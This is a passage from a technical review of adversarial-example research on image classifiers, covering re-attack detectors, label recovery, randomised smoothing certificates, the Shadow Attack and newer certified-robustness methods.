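The attack may also have discarded successful examples. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes a common fault in which an attack returns the last image it produced, even if that image isn't adversarial and an earlier one was. The fault affected the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four widely used libraries. In the experiment with the two-term loss, Δ reached its natural range after about 100 steps, just as the re-attack step count began to leave its own. Some images from around that point probably passed both tests. Yu and colleagues could have looked for them by running the detector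 on intermediate images, but they don't mention doing so.

### Detectors that flag inputs that are easy to re-attack

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) use a second attack for the opposite purpose in *Attack as Defense*. They count the iterations the attack needs and flag the input if the number is unusually low. They reason that training pushes benign images away from the boundary, while most attacks stop just after crossing it.

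They checked this with CLEVER scores, which estimate an input's distance to the boundary from the sizes of gradients around it. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.385 for benign images, 0.0005 for Carlini-Wagner examples, and 0.274 for FGSM examples, which often land further inside the wrong class. Computing one untargeted score took about 19 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, so the detector uses the number of attack iterations as a faster measure.

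Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, reproduced this detector. With IGSM as the second attack, it caught 99.6% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 but 81.2% of FGSM examples, and it flagged 13.4% of benign images. With a second attack that uses only the predicted labels, it flagged 3.6% of benign images but caught 52.4% of FGSM examples. None of the adversarial examples were designed to evade the detector.

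Zhao and colleagues tested informed attackers and report that attack success fell from 72% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 0% on MNIST. However, they combined their detector with adversarial training and a second detector for large distortions, so these results do not show that counting iterations is robust by itself. They argue that evading the detector generally requires a large, visible distortion, but OPTMARGIN's small distortions on CIFAR-10 are evidence against this.

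Morimoto and colleagues describe two more detectors of this kind. One, Attackdist, measures the size of the second perturbation instead of counting iterations. The other runs the Carlini-Wagner attack again and flags an input if its label changes unusually quickly. The title of *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) suggests a similar idea. Both detectors rely on the first attack having stopped very close to the boundary, and an attacker who knew about them would avoid stopping there.

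A combined defence would flag inputs that are much easier or much harder to attack than a benign image. The line search suggests that a second attack needs almost no effort just past the boundary, and more effort deep inside the wrong class than on a benign image. An attacker might therefore look for a point in between, where the effort should be about normal. The defender could count the steps of several different attacks, since the step counts might not all be normal at the same depth, but the attacker could also try many starting examples.

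### Recovering the original label

Morimoto and colleagues use a second attack to correct the label of an adversarial example. They take an input that a separate detector has flagged, run an untargeted attack on it until the label changes, and return the new label. If the first attack stopped just past the decision boundary, the nearest other class is usually the original one.

They tested this on 1,000 successful examples for each combination of seven attacks and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). For untargeted attacks, it recovered the correct label at least 91% of the time. The second perturbation was often tiny. Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 distortion of 0.157, and DeepFool reversed their labels with an average change of 0.0003. The two changes pointed in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.978 after reversing one of them.

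For comparison, they took a majority vote over 25 noisy copies, with noise of a fixed length. At the best length they tried, the vote corrected 82% of the Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, while the second attack corrected all of them. Like Cao and Gong's results, the vote's success suggests that the boundary bends around the wrong class.

The method was less reliable when the first attack aimed for a particular class. The next table shows how often it recovered the correct label on CIFAR-10 when the target was the network's second, third, fourth or fifth choice for the original image. The second attack was always FGSM. HopSkipJump is an attack that uses only the predicted labels.

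| First attack | Second choice | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.7% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 93.9% | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| JSMA | 99.3% | 89.6% | 82.6% | 76.7% |
| FGSM | 95.7% | 27.0% | 15.2% | 12.2% |

Morimoto and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. A third class may lie between the target class and the original one, or the second attack may start in the wrong direction. The attacks also differ in how much they distort the image. FGSM needed an average L2 change of 9.2 to reach the fifth choice, large enough to be obvious on a CIFAR-10 image. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed only 0.27, and about one in eight of its examples still kept the defender from recovering the right label.

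The method also depends on the detector in front of it, because it always changes the label. If the detector wrongly flags a correctly classified benign image, that image always gets a wrong label. With the iteration-counting detector (using IGSM) and FGSM as the second attack, accuracy was 86.6% on benign CIFAR-10 images, 99.5% on Carlini-Wagner examples and 63.2% on FGSM examples.

None of the experiments tested an attacker who knew about the correction step. Such an attacker could target several classes in turn, run the same second attack on each result, and keep an example that does not return to the correct label. Adding a margin might also help the attacker, because the nearest boundary could then lead into a third class.

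## Certified smoothing and the Shadow Attack

None of the detectors and votes described so far came with a proof, and informed attackers beat most of them. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the noise is Gaussian, the outcome of a majority vote can't change unless an attacker moves the input beyond a certain L2 distance. They call this kind of vote randomised smoothing. The guarantee covers every attack within that distance but none beyond it, and it doesn't ensure that the label is correct. The Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), exploits both limits.

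### The certified radius

Take any classifier f and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g gives an input x the label that f returns most often for x + η, where η adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

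R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the certified radius. A simpler version treats all the other classes as one, so that p_B = 1 − p_A:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Suppose σ = 0.5. If 80% of the noisy copies get the leading label, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84 and the radius is 0.42. If 99% do, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. A bare majority gives a radius of almost zero. (Persistence, the measure that Bell and colleagues proposed, works the other way round: it fixes the vote share and looks for the noise level.)

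The simpler formula gives no radius when the leading class has less than half the votes. With 45% for the leader and 10% for the runner-up, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.29. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the full formula helps most with strong noise, which spreads the votes over more classes.

### Why the formula holds

In the simplest case there are two classes, and f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker moves x by δ, label A wins the new vote when f gives it to more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. We know nothing about f except A's vote share at x, so we have to assume the arrangement of labels that helps the attacker most.

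In that arrangement, label A covers the points that become least likely when the noise is centred on x + δ instead of x. How much likelier or less likely a point becomes depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label A on the near side. To give label A its share p_A at x, this boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, A's share is

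Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

If σ = 0.5 and label A starts with 80% of the votes, then in the worst case a move of 0.2 reduces its share to 67% and a move of 0.42 reduces it to half.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For the vote, the formula gives a guaranteed radius, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius cannot be improved without knowing more about f, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same vote shares at the original input would give a different winner at the changed input.

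### From a vote to a certificate

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so a certificate needs a statistical estimate. The procedure has three steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and calculate a lower confidence bound on that label's true share.
3. If the bound is above one half, put it into the simpler formula and return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

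The second step uses new copies because a label that led the first count partly by luck would otherwise have an inflated share. Cohen and colleagues set the confidence level so that the chance of returning a false radius is at most 0.1%.

The number of copies limits the radius even if they all agree. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound on the share is 0.001^(1/n), which gives these maximum radii for σ = 0.5:

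| Noisy copies | Lower bound on vote share | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Returning a label without a radius is much faster, because 100 copies are often enough to show which class leads. Using 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also force it to abstain by making the vote nearly even, which takes a change slightly smaller than the true robust radius. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the long running time as the method's main weakness.

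The other requirement is a network that still works under heavy noise. A noisy photograph looks unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy copies of the training images. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00.

Region-based classification, the hypercube vote, did not train on noise, compute a confidence bound or allow abstention. With Gaussian noise as weak as Cao and Gong's noise on CIFAR-10, even 100,000 unanimous votes could certify a radius of at most 0.044. The minimal attack on an undefended network moved images by about 0.18, so the certificate would not have covered the changes that attackers were already making.

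### What the certificate says

A certified radius means that the classifier gives the same label to every point within that distance of the input. A classifier that labels every picture a deer therefore has the largest possible radius on all of them. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and argue against comparing defences by that average.

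Certified accuracy at radius r avoids the problem. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at r = 0.5. Apart from the small statistical risk, no attack that changes each test image by less than 0.5 can reduce accuracy below 49%.

These distances are small by human standards. An L2 change of 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 out of 255 each, or every value in a 224 × 224 photograph by about 0.7 out of 255. An attacker can therefore go well beyond the certified radius before anyone notices.

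### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi and colleagues looked for natural-looking images that get a wrong label with a large certified radius. They call such a certificate "spoofed".

For a wrong class t, the attack searches for the change δ that minimises

E[ ℓ(x + δ + η, t) ] + λ₁ C(δ) + λ₂ TV(δ) + λ₃ D(δ)

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for class t, averaged over noisy copies in much the same way as in the attacks that followed OPTMARGIN. It is low when nearly all the copies get the wrong label, which is also what produces a large radius. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ control three penalties, which replace the usual limit on L2 or L∞ distance:

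- C is a penalty on the average size of the change in each colour channel, which prevents large shifts in colour.
- TV, the total variation, measures how much the change differs between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it makes the change smooth.
- D measures how much the changes to the red, green and blue channels differ. A low value means that the attack mostly lightens or darkens the picture without altering its colours.

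Smooth shading can have a large L2 size without being obvious. If an attack changes every pixel value in an ImageNet photograph by 5 out of 255, lightening some areas and darkening others, the L2 distance is about 7.6. The largest radius that Cohen and colleagues' procedure could certify is about 3.8, even at σ = 1.00.

The attack ran for 300 steps and used 400 noisy copies. One version could change the three colour channels separately, and it found an adversarial example for every test image on which the classifier did not abstain. A stricter version made the same change to all three channels and succeeded on 98.5%. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a "hook" after the attack added soft shading to the picture. The claim that such changes are hard to see is based on example pictures, not on a test with viewers.

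### Radii of natural and attacked images

The table compares the mean certified radii of natural images with those of Shadow Attack images. The last two columns show how much the radii vary within each group.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Mean, natural | Mean, attacked | Standard deviation, natural | Standard deviation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
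| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.234 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.556 | 0.442 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.217 | 0.191 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.519 | 0.322 |

On CIFAR-10, attacked images had larger radii on average than natural images across the networks and noise levels. Ghiasi and colleagues give this as their overall summary, but it does not hold for ImageNet, where the difference is negligible at σ = 0.25 and natural images had clearly larger radii at the two higher noise levels. The ImageNet attack might have been stronger if it had tried more than ten of the 999 wrong classes for each picture, a limit set to save computing time.

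Even so, the radius isn't a good detector on ImageNet, because the radii of natural and attacked images overlap too much. Suppose a defender at σ = 0.50 rejects the 5% of natural images with the smallest radii. If the radii are roughly normally distributed, the threshold is about 0.25, and it catches only about a quarter of the attacked images. At σ = 1.00, the same rule catches about 8%. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, it would catch almost none. These are rough estimates from the means and standard deviations.

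The radii also give a minimum size for the attack. If g gives a natural image and its attacked version different labels, their certified balls cannot overlap, so the distance between the images is at least the sum of the two radii. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, the average sum is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. That is about six times the size of a minimal attack on an undefended network, but it is an RMS change of only about 5 out of 255.

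Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained smoothed classifier. Such training produces larger certified radii. At σ = 0.50 on CIFAR-10, natural images had a mean radius of 0.60 and attacked ones 0.65. Adversarial training had closed most of the gap, but the attacked images still had the larger mean radius.

### Spoofing a certificate that uses no noise

The same approach also works on CROWN-IBP, a defence that does not use sampling. CROWN-IBP is one of a family of methods called interval bound propagation. For a chosen L∞ limit ε, it starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates, layer by layer, the possible range of each later value in the network. It issues a certificate if these ranges show that no other class could overtake the predicted one. The certificate has no statistical uncertainty, but the ranges tend to be wider than necessary, so many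 robust inputs are not certified.

To spoof these certificates, Ghiasi and colleagues replaced the noise-averaged loss with the loss used to train such networks, which rewards tight bounds. They attacked published CIFAR-10 networks, and the next table gives the averages for each group, calculated from their error rates. An error is any image that does not meet the description in the column heading.

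| Certified limit ε | Networks | Natural images with a correct, certified label | Attacked images with a wrong, certified label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

In all four groups, attacked images received certificates for wrong labels more often than natural images received them for correct labels. The attack's success rate at ε = 2/255 is "roughly 15%" in the paper's text, but the rate implied by its table is 46% to 50%, so the text is probably wrong.

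### Accuracy within a radius and evidence of tampering

All the spoofed certificates are true, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. The label stays the same throughout the ball around the attacked picture. The original picture's certificate was also true, because the attack moved outside its radius. The title *Breaking certified defenses* therefore overstates the result. The attack does not lower any system's certified accuracy, because certified accuracy does not cover changes that large.

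What fails is an inference that a user might draw from a large radius, namely that nobody has tampered with the picture. Suppose a system receives an input with a certified radius of 0.5. The label is correct if two further conditions hold:

- The attacker changed the original by less than 0.5.
- The system labels the original correctly.

If the original picture is inside the certified ball around the input, and the classifier labels the original correctly, then the label it gives the input is also right. But the defender cannot check either condition from the input alone. The Shadow Attack violates the first condition, and a large certified radius around the altered picture does not reveal this.

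Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) take this criticism further in *Position*, arguing that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security" because users will read a guarantee about nearby labels as a guarantee against manipulation. They point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, and that from an adversarial example this change may lead back to the correct class. They accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii, but regard this as a heuristic without theoretical support. The ImageNet results for the Shadow Attack fit that description.

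They also object that researchers need to know the true labels of their test images to describe the radius as a distance to the nearest adversarial example. This is a weaker criticism of certified accuracy. If 49% of a representative test set is certifiably correct at a radius of 0.5, roughly 49% of similar images the system meets in use will stay correct under any change smaller than that. The operator does not know which images those are, but can use the figure to compare systems or to decide whether one is good enough.

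The distance measure also limits these certificates. An L2 certificate covers an L∞ change only if that change is smaller than the radius divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For a radius of 1.0, that bound is about 4.6 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 out of 255 on ImageNet. Rotating or shifting a picture can move it much further in L2 distance than any of these certificates cover, although a person would see the same object.

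### Using certificates to guide an attack

A certificate can also help an attacker find a small adversarial change. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses the certified radius at every step. While the label is still correct, there is no wrong label within the radius, so the attacker can jump past that distance. Once the label is wrong, the attacker can move straight back towards the original by up to the new radius without losing the wrong label. The attack keeps a small certificate on the finished example, since a radius of zero might make a defender suspicious.

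On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the attack succeeded on 91% of images with a median L2 perturbation of 0.83, while PGD succeeded on 92% with a median of 0.92. Cullen and colleagues report a much larger advantage on ImageNet, where the median was 1.14 for their attack and 2.05 for PGD. But their attack succeeded on only 63% of those images, compared with 82% for PGD, and the medians leave out the failures. If it failed on the harder images, the medians make its advantage look larger than it is.

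The CIFAR-10 adversarial examples were typically 56% further from the original images than the certified radius. The nearest change of label lies somewhere between these two distances, so the certificates are not extremely conservative.

The paper recommends publishing only the predicted label as a defence. Withholding just the radius is not enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate it. Hiding the vote shares too would make the attack more work for an outsider, who would have to build a substitute model, but it would not hinder a white-box attacker, who can run the vote privately.

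### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy has risen considerably since 2019, mainly because newer methods handle the noise better. One successful method passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a type of image generator that has learned to remove noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares this method with its own and an earlier one called Multiscale, both of which choose a noise level for each image. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at different L2 radii, with the 2019 results for comparison.

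| Method | Noise level σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | best for each radius | – | 49% | 37% | – | 19% |
| Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | chosen per image | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

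The newer methods used 10,000 noisy copies per image. At σ = 0.5 this caps the radius at 1.60, which explains the 0% at a radius of 2.0. (Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.50 for their 19% at that radius. With their usual 100,000 copies the cap would be 1.91, so they probably meant σ = 1.00.)

Dual smoothing uses a second smoothed network to pick the noise level. The proof still works if that choice is the same for every input in the certified ball, so the final radius is the smaller of the radius certified for the noise level and the radius certified for the label. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing. Sun and colleagues emphasise relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but diffusion denoising with σ fixed at 0.5 did better than both methods at all three radii. Choosing the noise for each image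 is useful mainly to a defender who also needs some protection at larger radii and does not want to run two systems.

Diffusion models also need a lot of computation. One system took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead trained one network to give similar internal representations to an image at different noise levels, then taught it the class labels. The network needs only one pass per noisy copy. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than a diffusion-based method, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with 85 times less computation to run the system.

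Other researchers avoid sampling by limiting how fast a network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance of 1 can change the gap between two class scores by at most K, then a gap of size m certifies a radius of m/K. In an ordinary network, a confidence margin gives little information about distance because nobody has a useful value for K. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks mostly from operations that preserve distances, which keeps K small and accurately known. One pass through the network then gives a certificate with no statistical risk. They scale the design to between one and two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. At a radius of 1, they improve certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over those earlier networks.

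*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing scales better to large datasets and models than exact methods do, and that it gives higher certified accuracy. The paper's own contribution is a way to run the compute-intensive certification on fewer inputs while keeping a formal guarantee, which applies to the inputs as a group and not to each one separately.
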